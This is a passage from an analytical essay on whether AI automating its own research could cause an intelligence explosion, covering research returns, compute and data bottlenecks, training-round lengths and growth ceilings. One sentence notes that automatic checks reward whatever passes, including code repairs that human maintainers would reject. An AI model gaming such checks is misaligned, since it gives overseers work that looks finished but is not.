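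El Louadi is right that in a complete loop, with chips fixed and r above 1, each doubling would take less time than the last, and therefore less computing power. However, that prediction applies only once AI does nearly all of the research, and people still did most of it in the years he examined. His claim that no acceleration has appeared is also out of date, since METR judged in October 2026 that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

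His better point is that companies made the progress of those years by using enormous and growing inputs, which people controlled. This is why nobody can infer r directly from past progress, though it doesn't show that r is below 1.

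## Computing power, data and tasks left to people

The equation behind r assumes that AI research needs only researchers. Real research also needs chips for experiments, data for training and, so far, people. The fourth premise is that none of these slows the loop. Whether that is true depends on how well more of one input can make up for a shortage of another.

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one makes up for less of the other, as gas can replace coal in generating electricity. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, like the pilots and planes in Amodei's example. Economists measure the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If wages rise by 1% compared with the price of machines, companies use σ% more machines per worker. Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1, and adding enough of one can then raise output without limit even if the amount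 of the other is fixed. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the fixed input puts a ceiling on output.

Suppose AI can do 90 days' worth of the work in a 100-day research project, and people must do the other 10 days' worth at their old pace.

| AI's part goes faster by a factor of | Days for AI's part | Days for people's part | Whole project goes faster by | People's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
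| 1 | 90 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 5.3 | 53% |
| 100 | 0.9 | 10 | 9.2 | 92% |
| infinity | 0 | 10 | 10 | 100% |

The fourth column shows Amdahl's law again. The last column illustrates the Baumol effect, which the economist William Baumol described in 1967. As farming and manufacturing became more productive, their share of the economy shrank, while the share of services that had improved slowly grew. An economy's growth therefore depends more on its other sectors as some sectors become more productive.

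### Research with some tasks left over

The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied Baumol's reasoning to research itself. They treat research as a large set of tasks that are complements, so its output depends on the "weak links", the tasks that improve least. Growth is then limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve". How much AI speeds up research in the long run depends on how far automation goes:

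- If AI takes over a fixed share of the tasks and gets no further, research gets a one-off boost. Its long-run growth rate stays what it was, because human researchers are still the scarce input.
- If AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, growth is permanently faster but steady. The same number of people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which has much the same effect as hiring more of them.
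- If AI takes over every task, growth accelerates, and in their equations it reaches infinity at a finite date.

Automating 99% of research is therefore very different in the long run from automating all of it. The difference may be hard to notice in the short run, because even the one-off boost from automating 99% could be very large.

Aghion and colleagues assume that machines and researchers are complements for a historical reason. If the two were substitutes, accumulating machines would already be enough for explosive growth, without any AI. This is a good argument about the economy of the past two centuries, but it is weaker evidence about machines that can think of an experiment and interpret its result, which the machines of that period could not do.

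In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones uses computers to illustrate weak links. A desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but people's productivity has not risen nearly as much. He expects weak links to slow the effects of AI, but thinks automating intelligence could well accelerate economic growth.

### How much computing power goes to experiments

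Researchers run experiments because they can rarely tell in advance which changes to a model will help, and at what scale. Epoch AI estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments in 2024. Press reports put the company's spending at $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed that cost was spread over two years, so it counted $2 billion for research, for a total of $5 billion. It then subtracted about $500 million, its estimate of the cost of the final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5.

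The other 90% covers everything else, including synthetic data and unreleased models, so "experiments" is a slightly imprecise label for it. The spending totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter of that year were projections.

Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they went public. Final training runs took 12.3% of spending on computing power for research and development at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Their share of the calculations performed was larger, because experiments leave chips idle more often when jobs fail and researchers stop to debug them.

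These budgets show that companies value experiments highly. According to Cunningham and colleagues, if a company divides its research budget well, 1% more of any input raises research effort by 1% multiplied by that input's share of the budget. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute makes up about two thirds of the research budget. By that estimate, hiring 1% more researchers without buying more chips raises research effort by only about a third of a percent.

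If σ is exactly 1, this relation holds for large changes as well as small ones. Adding more automated researchers would still speed up research without limit, but the effective value of r would be only a third as large. The highest central estimate of r for language models, 1.89, would fall to about 0.6, well below what an explosion needs. If σ is above 1, this reduction disappears as AI labour grows, because that labour increasingly replaces chips. If σ is below 1, the supply of chips puts a hard limit on how much research can speed up. Hardly anyone has tried to measure σ, although the argument depends heavily on it.

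### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. For each observation, they estimated the number of staff, the average wage, the price of renting chips and the amount of research compute. They then looked at how the companies' mix of chips and staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages.

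In the first version of the model, the inputs to research are people and raw computing power. A 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing went with a 2.6% rise in computing per employee. That puts σ at 2.58, which means computing power and people are strong substitutes, and an explosion is possible if r is above 1.

In their second version, the inputs are people and "frontier experiments", meaning experiments near the size of the company's largest models. As those models grew, each frontier experiment needed more computing, so experiments became more expensive relative to people even though computing became cheaper. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at −0.10 in this version. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, people and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, so extra researchers would add nothing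 without extra experiments. With σ below 1, an explosion could happen only if ideas became easier to find as technology advanced. In that case a constant staff of human researchers could cause one, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Both results come from the companies spending a growing share of their budgets on chips. If chips were getting cheaper, the companies were switching to the cheaper input, as buyers do with substitutes. If they needed frontier experiments, they were paying more for something they could not do without, as buyers do with complements.

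The second result is less reliable than the first. Because there were no yearly figures for research compute, Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. They count frontier experiments by dividing research compute by training compute, so this assumption makes the count constant. The data therefore can't show whether companies ran more or fewer such experiments as prices changed, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be "badly wrong".

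The first result isn't robust either. Calculating the price of computing differently lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89. The study describes the results of all its checks as qualitatively similar, but this one moves σ below 1, the dividing line between substitutes and complements. Using only the years from 2020 onwards gave an estimate of 1.49, with a margin of error that included values below 1. The staff figures also include employees who weren't researchers. The study is most useful for showing that the answer depends on whether researchers need experiments near the frontier, which its 27 rough observations can't settle.

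### How fast research could go on a fixed stock of chips

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calculates, for each value of σ, the maximum speed-up in AI software progress if a company had unlimited AI researchers but no more chips than today. His results, in the second column below, give chips and researchers equal weight. The third column repeats the calculation with a two-thirds weight on chips, the share that Ho and Whitfill use.

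| σ | Maximum speed-up, chips weighted at one half | Maximum speed-up, chips weighted at two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.67 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 0.71 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 7.6 |
| 0.87 | about 100 | 15 |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 | 58 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily machinery can replace labour. Studies of the wider economy mostly put it between about 0.45 and 0.87, and one study of American manufacturing found 0.7. If the value for AI research were also 0.7, progress could become at most about six times as fast, and diminishing returns would then slow it down again.

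Davidson thinks AI research is much less constrained than a factory. He finds a maximum speed-up below 10-fold implausible and places σ most likely between 0.83 and 1. But his intuition is about the maximum speed-up, and the σ it implies depends on the weights. If chips have a weight of two thirds, a σ of 0.83 gives a maximum of 7.6, which he would reject.

One of his reasons is that the economic studies cover small changes. The ratio of workers to machines typically varies by a factor of about two, whereas automation could multiply research labour by thousands or more. Nobody has tested the formula over such a range. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every employee were as good as the best one. Their median answer was six times. Eight guesses are little evidence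 for the exact figure, but the distinction matters because a better researcher can get more out of the same experiments.

Davidson also expects each experiment to need less computing power. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. This doesn't help if the only informative experiments are near-frontier ones, on models close to the largest size, since the largest models grow too. Davidson replies that the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments fell considerably over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. Progress didn't slow, as it should have if those experiments were essential. That is good evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck claim, that extra researchers are useless without more near-frontier experiments. It is weaker evidence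 about what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, because the total computing power available for experiments grew over the same period.

Researchers could also learn more from small runs. If they can predict how a change will behave at full scale from an experiment a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand such experiments with the computing power of one frontier experiment. Chan and colleagues report that extrapolation from very small scales is already possible for some purposes, but they consider the evidence on compute mixed overall. A company that judged each idea by one small experiment could have undervalued the Transformer, which benefits greatly from scale. Testing each idea at several small sizes would help, since an advantage like the Transformer's should grow from one size to the next.

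However, Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed improvement in extrapolation has no effect on the conditions for an explosion. It raises the speed of research once. For the ceiling to keep rising, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones.

Some improvements need no big experiments. AI systems can write faster code for the chips, build better tools around an existing model, or use one model to produce training data for the next. Davidson argues that a company needs only one such route to superintelligence to work, so its progress depends on the best route and isn't limited by the worst. That would hold if one route could lead all the way to superintelligence. But the gains from faster code have a low limit, and nobody knows how much better tools can improve a fixed model's performance.

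Davidson estimates a 10% to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion despite the compute bottleneck. He defines this as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year, with no new hardware. That is nearly 17 doublings, which would take more than six years at the present pace of one doubling every four and a half months. A smaller explosion would be more likely, because he expects the shortage of chips to matter mainly after software has improved a great deal.

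### Competing uses for the chips

AI systems that do research also run on chips, so they compete with experiments for computing power. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started below 1%, so the increase is weak evidence of how much compute experiments have lost so far. If the share keeps growing, though, the company will have to choose between running more AI researchers and running more experiments for them.

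Training needs chips as well, and some better algorithms are useful only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues show what this could mean with a deliberately extreme equation:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here T is training compute and A is algorithmic quality. If T is 100 and A rises from 10 to 100, capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000. If A then rises to 1,000, capability stays at 10,000, because the training run isn't large enough to benefit from the better algorithms. Many automated researchers could keep discovering better methods that the company couldn't use.

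This extreme case may never arise. Past algorithms may have suited large runs because companies expected their runs to keep growing and looked for methods that would work well at that scale. A company that expected no more chips would look for different methods. No leading company expects its supply of chips to stop growing. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Assuming a fixed stock of chips helps test whether software alone could cause an explosion, but it overstates the shortage of chips.

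### Where training data can come from

Language models learned most of what they know from text that people wrote. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Demonstrations by experts, the other traditional source, become less useful once a system surpasses the experts. A mathematician, for example, can write out worked solutions for a system that is worse at mathematics, but has little to demonstrate to one that is better.

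Companies behind the frontier can train their models on the outputs of better ones. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. This may be one reason MiniMax could spend a larger share of its compute on final training runs than OpenAI did. The leading company has no better model to copy, and an intelligence explosion would have to go beyond the best existing model.

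The seriousness of the data shortage depends on what algorithmic progress consists of. Cunningham and colleagues cite one argument that better algorithms mostly let a model learn more from the same data, in which case the shortage matters less. They also cite Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is progress in data. Companies have filtered out bad text and paid for carefully made training material. If he is right, some past gains can't be repeated. For example, a company can improve its next model by removing duplicate pages from a collection of web text, but only once for each collection.

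Developers can get around the limits of human data mainly by checking a model's answers automatically, as they already do when training models in mathematics and programming. Nobody needs to show the model a good solution, so it can find methods that no person has used. The supply of data then depends on problems and computing power instead of human writing.

AI research is better suited than most fields to learning from feedback instead of human data. An agent can change a training program, run it and see within hours whether the model learned faster. Chan and colleagues note that progress in biology may have to rely on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback. A shortage of human data is therefore more likely to make progress uneven across fields than to stop it everywhere.

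Automatic checks have two weaknesses even in AI research. They reward whatever passes, including code repairs that human maintainers would have rejected. They also work best for questions with quick answers, such as whether a training program runs faster. It is harder to check whether a research direction was worth two years, and no company can generate thousands of examples of that overnight. People also still build many of the problems. AI systems could help with this, and Cunningham and colleagues think developers are only beginning to learn how to do it well.

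### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli asks what happens when AI takes over research tasks gradually and people do the rest. He starts from the Jones equation but replaces the number of researchers with R, the research that people and AI systems accomplish together:

growth rate of A = δ R^λ / A^β

As before, A is the level of AI technology, λ allows for duplicated effort and β for ideas getting harder to find. The number of people, L, and the stock of chips are both fixed. R then has two ceilings:

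1. **The supply of labour.** Research can't exceed the work of all the people and AI systems combined. With a fixed stock of chips, the supply of AI labour grows only as AI gets more done per chip. Suppose this efficiency rises in proportion to A^η (eta).
2. **The tasks only people can do.** Let h be their share of all tasks. Even with unlimited AI labour, research can't exceed L / h^(1/(1−σ)), where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose h shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ) (mu). The ceiling then rises in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)).

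For progress to keep accelerating, R^λ has to grow faster than A^β. Both ceilings must rise quickly enough to allow this, which gives two conditions:

- efficiency: λη > β
- capability: λμ > (1 − σ)β

Dividing each inequality by its right-hand side gives a return that must be above 1. The efficiency return, λη/β, is the familiar r, measured by how efficiently AI systems run. The capability return is λμ/((1 − σ)β). In the long run, the lower of the two determines whether progress accelerates.

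A large surplus on one side therefore can't make up for a shortfall on the other. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because nothing else in his model increases the number of AI workers.

The height of the second ceiling depends heavily on σ. If people keep a tenth of the tasks and nothing can make up for a shortage of their work, σ is 0 and the ceiling is ten times the original output, as in the 100-day project. At his baseline of 0.61, more of everything else can partly make up for the shortage, and the ceiling is about 370 times the original output. But he took 0.61 from a model of the whole economy, and he notes that nobody has estimated σ for AI research.

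His model also shows how an explosion could happen without complete automation. Aghion and colleagues describe a steady case in which AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Tadepalli instead ties automation to the level of technology, so people's share of the tasks shrinks faster when technology advances faster. Some tasks always remain, but progress can still accelerate if people's share falls quickly enough.

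### Why efficiency is the tighter limit

At Tadepalli's baseline values, the efficiency return is 1.07 and the capability return is 3.45. Both are above 1, so the model predicts an explosion. If the efficiency return were about 6% lower, the model would not predict one, and nobody can measure efficiency that precisely.

He derived the capability figure, the newer contribution, from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to better software. The rest came from larger training runs and would stop if the stock of chips stopped growing. To convert longer tasks into a share of research, he looked at how long skilled people took to do 96 of METR's tasks. He estimated from the longer ones that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people. If people had 10% of the work left, one doubling would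 reduce that to about 4%.

This conversion is the least convincing part of the paper. It depends on the 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours, whereas research projects can last months. The model also assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon, but length is only one source of difficulty. An experienced researcher may take an hour to choose which of five projects to pursue, and AI might still be bad at that long after it can write code that would take a person a week. If such tasks are hard to automate, people's share will shrink more slowly than he estimates, and capability could be the tighter limit after all.

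To allow for uncertainty in the numbers, he drew values for six inputs at random from plausible ranges and repeated this 200,000 times.

| Conditions that hold | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of draws. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

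The 49% is the share of draws that produce an intelligence explosion, using ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. He says explicitly that it is not the probability of an explosion, and other reasonable choices would change it. For example, only one of the four estimates behind his rate of efficiency progress measures the cost of running a model, which his theory requires. Using that estimate alone would raise the central efficiency return from 1.07 to about 1.36, and more than half of the draws would then presumably produce an explosion.

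The 49% is also conditional on the model being right, and the model omits experimental compute. A shortage of chips for experiments could therefore prevent an explosion even in draws where both conditions hold. AI also never takes over the last task in the model, and the model doesn't separately represent a system with better research judgement than any person. These two omissions could make an explosion look less likely than it is, but nobody knows how far they offset the missing limit on compute.

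### Growth spurts

One of the models Cunningham and colleagues use shows how the growth spurts they expect would end. In this model, building an AI system requires two algorithms, and AI helps to improve only one of them. The total computing required is the sum of what the two algorithms use.

Suppose a system runs two algorithms that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI halves what the second one uses in every round of research. The total falls from 100 to 75, then to 62.5, 56.3 and 53.1. The first round makes the system 33% more efficient, the second 20%, the third 11% and the fourth 6%. The second algorithm is still improving at the same rate, but it now uses so little of the total that halving it again makes little difference. The system can never become more than twice as efficient as it was at the start unless someone improves the first algorithm.

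Even if AI halved the computation needed by the second algorithm faster and faster, the spurt would only end sooner. A spurt can still be large. If the part that AI can improve accounts for 99% of the computation at the start, the whole system could become up to 100 times as efficient before the rest limits further gains.

The first improvements will most likely come where testing takes little computing power, such as making a finished model run faster or getting better answers out of it. New network designs are harder, because testing them properly may take large training runs. Early acceleration is therefore hard to interpret, and the probable doubling of speed that METR found at Anthropic could be the start of either a temporary spurt or an intelligence explosion.

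Several spurts in a row could also add up to something close to an explosion. In the example, if AI learned to improve the first algorithm after the fourth round, and from then on halved the resources each algorithm needs every round, the whole system would again double in efficiency each round. AI would have to learn this with little help from further gains in the second algorithm, which by then would add almost nothing to overall efficiency.

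## How long each round takes and where growth must stop

Even a company with enough chips, enough data and no tasks that still need people would have to wait for its next model to finish training. So the fourth premise, that nothing else holds the loop back, also depends on how long training takes. Most equations for an intelligence explosion leave out this wait, because in them every improvement adds to research ability as soon as it is discovered.

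Toby Ord works out what the wait changes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He starts from the smooth equation that Moravec also used, with a constant k that sets the pace:

dA/dt = kA^p

Suppose the capability or efficiency of AI, A, grows at the rate dA/dt = kA^p. Growth is exponential if p is 1. If p is greater than 1, A becomes infinite in a finite time, which is 1/(k(p − 1)) when A starts at 1.

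The Jones equation takes this form once AI does all the research, with p = 1 + λ − β, so p is above 1 exactly when r is. With the averages that Chan and colleagues use, p is 1.39, which matches their r only because β happens to be almost exactly 1. Because p is above 1, their series of ever shorter doublings would reach infinity after 19 months.

Real feedback comes in steps. If a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, each sound takes about a tenth of a second to come back louder, and the howl rises like a staircase. The steps are so short that a smooth equation describes the howl well enough. In AI development a step can last months. Ord calls its length the generation time, and replaces the smooth equation with a rule for each round:

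ability after the next round = ability now + the gain from this round

If each round takes at least three months, at most four fit into a year. Ability then stays finite at every date, however large each gain is, because a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity. Rounds that double ability raise it 16-fold in a year. Even rounds that square it give a finite result, taking a score of 10 to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, and after a year to 10 million billion.

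The wait between rounds has much less effect on the first year or two. Suppose the equation and numbers of Chan and colleagues hold, but better AI joins the research only once every three months. Progress is then more than ten times as fast after 21 months, compared with 17 if every improvement took effect at once. Reaching that speed takes 24 months with six-month rounds and 36 with yearly rounds. Rounds keep progress from becoming infinitely fast at 19 months, but they delay the tenfold speed-up by only four months to about a year and a half.

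### When infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time

Rounds could also get shorter. If the first takes three months, the next a month and a half, the next three weeks or so, and each later one half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into six months. Solomonoff's example of ever faster chip researchers, as Ord tells it, has the same form. Ord proves that growth in rounds reaches infinity if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

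1. The round times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum.
2. The gains, added together, exceed every limit.

Ability becomes infinite by a finite date only if the rounds' lengths add up to a finite time and their gains add up without limit. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 months and so on get as short as you like, but their total length grows without limit, so ability stays finite at every date even if the gains are huge. Rounds of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 months and so on add up to less than two months, and a gain of one point per round is then enough to make ability infinite. So the outcome depends almost entirely on how fast the rounds shorten.

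Ord thinks it very unlikely that round times can get arbitrarily close to zero. But the length of the shortest possible round still matters a great deal. In the table, every round doubles ability, and each takes half as long as the last until rounds reach a minimum length.

| Shortest possible round | Doublings in the first year | Rise in ability |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 4 | 16-fold |
| One month | 9 | about 500-fold |
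| A quarter of a month | 29 | about 540 million-fold |
| No minimum | infinitely many by month six | no limit |

The third row shows that proving growth can't be infinite offers little reassurance. It is not a forecast, because a week of research would be unlikely to keep achieving as much as three months did, round after round. In the two middle rows, growth is faster than exponential for a while and then settles into a very fast exponential. If a government had only a year to respond, it would matter little whether the curve had a vertical asymptote. Even a tenfold speed-up that left the shape of the curve unchanged would bring a decade of progress every year, and Ord considers that dangerous enough.

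The smooth equation makes it easy to confuse the two kinds of growth, because every p above 1 gives both. Suppose some measure of AI rises by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continues, the measure rises about 310-fold in the first year and never becomes infinite, yet an economist who fitted the usual equation would conclude that it will. Ord concludes that nobody can confirm or rule out growth to infinity from measurements over a limited period, since it depends on the whole path. He wants companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

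*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) replaces steady progress with improvements that arrive at random. The threshold for an explosion stays the same, but the predicted date becomes a range of dates. Even for someone who knew all the parameters, that range would shrink only in proportion to the time left. If the typical error were six months with a year to go, it would still be about a month with two months to go. The mathematics again requires the waits between improvements to shrink towards zero, so the exact date at which growth becomes infinite means little. But the forecasting problem probably applies to any process in which a few lucky discoveries speed up the rest.

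### How long a round takes now

The slowest step in improving software is usually the training run, which can take three months or more. Epoch AI found in July 2025 that the training time of leading language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expected this growth to stop around 2027, when runs would take about nine months, but gave a range of August 2025 to September 2029.

A training run that lasts too long achieves less than one that starts later with better chips and algorithms. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues made this argument in *The longest training run* (2022) and put the limit at 14 to 15 months. Suppose a run has to finish on a fixed date and lasts T years. A longer run gets more chip time, in proportion to T, but has to start with older technology. If technology improves at a continuous rate g, the result is proportional to T·e^(−gT), which is highest when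 T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumed that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and chips 1.35-fold. That makes g about 1.4 and the best length 8.6 months, which matches Epoch's central estimate.

A typical large training run takes three months today, but the same formula suggests that an intelligence explosion would make runs shorter. If algorithms improved at ten times the present rate, the best length would fall to about a month, because anyone who trained for longer would finish with an obsolete model.

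In a rough research note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson concluded that retraining would slow the acceleration without stopping it, because developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. In his spreadsheet model, an explosion that starts with 100-day runs takes about three times as long as one without retraining, and more than ten months in total unless the other assumptions are very extreme. Starting with 30-day runs, it takes about twice as long as one without retraining, and more than seven months in total. These figures are guesses based on other guesses, but they are a useful check on accounts in which the explosion takes only a few days.

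Developers can improve an AI system without new pretraining, either by repeatedly post-training the same model or by rewriting the software around it, which Ord calls a loop of seconds. He expects such short loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model stays the same. An agent that keeps redesigning its own tools may get somewhat better, but most of what makes a good AI researcher is in the weights. Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows how far these workarounds can go. The company also doesn't have to wait for a model's public release. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and the announcement, and the company's own researchers can already be using the model during that time.

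Hardware rounds take far longer than software rounds, so if rounds do shrink to weeks, they will be software rounds. A new chip plant takes years to build, and Ord suggests that a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits, could take decades. Large purchases of computing power are also slow. Epoch AI estimates that each further tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the lead time, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster at OpenAI from about 2030 to about 2035.

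Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a speed limit from the delay before an improvement feeds back into research. He defines R as the ratio of how much a small improvement raises later research productivity to how much harder it makes the next improvement. If R is above 1, improvements amplify from round to round, but at a rate of at most ln(R)/τ, where τ is the delay, however much research a company does. If R is 2 and the delay is six months, an extra gain in capability doubles every six months at best. More researchers bring a company closer to this limit, but only a shorter delay or a higher R can raise it.

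### Research that has to happen in order

Adding AI researchers could shorten a round only if they can divide up its work. The Jones equation sets no limit on how much adding researchers can speed up progress. With λ at 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast, and a million times as many make progress a thousand times as fast.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. He imagines a factory that makes robots. However many of today's engineers join the team, with today's tools, they won't double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because someone has to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let more people test ideas at once. Trammell calls such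 tools "parallelization technology" and makes research depend on whichever is scarcer:

effective research = the smaller of (research inputs, what parallelization technology can put to use)

Suppose a company can run 20 million AI researchers, but its tools can usefully coordinate only 100,000 of them. Running 40 million would achieve nothing, because the effective workforce doubles only when the coordination limit does. Working out how to double that limit is itself research, with its own steps that must happen in order.

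Trammell gives two reasons why AI research is like this. First, experiments have what he calls serial depth, since each step of a training run starts from the result of the last. More chips allow more runs side by side, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes a single run finish sooner. Second, researchers have to coordinate by avoiding repeated work, learning from each other's results and combining what they find. He expects AI systems to be much easier to coordinate than people because they can share what they know instantly. That could bring a large jump when AI takes over the research, followed by slower gains as the company runs into the new limit.

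What happens after full automation then depends on how fast parallelization technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the supply of AI researchers, the usual models are right, and r above 1 means that progress accelerates.
- If it falls behind them but still improves faster than AI technology as a whole, an explosion happens more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without setting off continuing acceleration.

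In the model, there is still no explosion if r is below 1, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to produce one. This weakens every estimate that treats r as the deciding number. Trammell has no estimate of where the limit is or how fast it rises, and he doesn't claim that it will delay an explosion. He also points out that AI researchers could become more intelligent instead of more numerous, which his limit on numbers wouldn't prevent. To measure the limit, he suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for the same length of time and seeing when extra agents stop helping. A company could run a version of that experiment now.

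### Ceilings

Growth also has to stop somewhere, and a drag like Benford's "resistive term" can level off even growth that is faster than exponential. Ord lists several possible ceilings. The most distant is the limit of intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner would need experiments and couldn't predict a chaotic system far ahead. Long before that, a civilisation might run short of resources, because the Sun is one of some 200 billion stars in the galaxy and the others are far away. The best possible silicon chip may be well below what physics allows, and the best possible neural network well below what another kind of algorithm could do on the same chips. Training data may lack whole areas of knowledge that nobody has written down. Growth might also stall before reaching any of these limits because of a flaw in the AI that started it. An intelligence explosion could therefore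 end at very different levels of intelligence, and need not end close to omniscience.

The data ceiling is disputed. In a 2026 analysis published by Forethought, the author tried hard to find data bottlenecks that would keep an intelligence explosion from accelerating, but ended up sceptical that any would. One possible bottleneck was that today's algorithms might need millions of recorded attempts at every job, which could take years or decades to collect. This objection is serious for present algorithms, but an algorithm that learned from far fewer examples would weaken it, and finding one is the kind of work automated researchers would do.

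The most important limit on a software intelligence explosion is how good algorithms can get on a fixed stock of chips. The tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues calculate requires software to improve about 500-fold. If only a 50-fold improvement remains, their equation gives a speed-up of less than fivefold. Another 500-fold improvement doesn't seem outlandish after the 700-fold gain since GPT-2, but nobody knows how much is left. Davidson and Tom Houlden's model for Forethought includes both a limit on software and diminishing returns to parallel work. They take what they call an intermediate view, in which they expect progress to accelerate significantly more at about the time AI surpasses the best people across science and engineering.

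Burtsev's scenarios show why a ceiling is poor evidence that the rise will be slow or small. They all have the same ceiling and differ only in the strength of the feedback. He labels the threshold halfway to the ceiling AGI and the one four fifths of the way up superintelligence.

| Strength of feedback | Years to the first threshold | Years to the second | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 96 | 72 |
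| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to illustrate different behaviour, assumed a delay of half a year, and took the 24-year baseline from surveys of experts, so none of the dates is a prediction. In the last row, the feedback still fades as AI approaches the ceiling, but only after most of the rise has taken place within five years.

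### From human speed to a plateau

Ord combines the minimum round time with a ceiling, and assumes that each round multiplies ability by the same factor. Growth then goes through four phases:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter. The growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The rounds can't get any shorter. Growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
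4. The remaining improvements run out, and ability levels off.

This sequence seems more plausible than a curve that heads for infinity or one that never bends upwards, though the factor per round could easily shrink before the rounds reach their minimum length. It also puts the greatest rise, unexpectedly, in the period of plain exponential growth. Suppose software can still improve a million-fold, which is about 20 doublings. At the present 4.5 months each, they would take seven and a half years. At two weeks each, they would take about nine months, all of it plain exponential growth. If only an eightfold improvement remained, or three doublings, the plateau might arrive before the rounds had become much shorter.

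## How strong the loop is in 2026

The loop can fail at any link, so nobody can judge its strength from one link alone. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply three numbers:

1. The return to research, r, is how many per cent more efficient algorithms become for each 1% increase in research effort.
2. The response of research effort to capability is how much more research gets done when AI models improve.
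3. The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency is how much the models improve when the algorithms do.

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without any growth in staff or chips. Most equations for an intelligence explosion leave out the second and third numbers. This amounts to assuming that research labour grows in proportion to software quality, so that the product of those two numbers is 1. That may be reasonable once AI does all the research, but Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of it.

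Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Past models gained about 4.5 points for each doubling of training compute, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency is worth the same. In their units, that makes the third number 6.5. The first is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and chips have all grown roughly threefold a year. The second must therefore be at least 1/6.5, so each extra ECI point must make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by 15%.

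The estimate of the actual figure starts from February 2025, when Anthropic released its first coding agent together with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Studies had not then established that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded.

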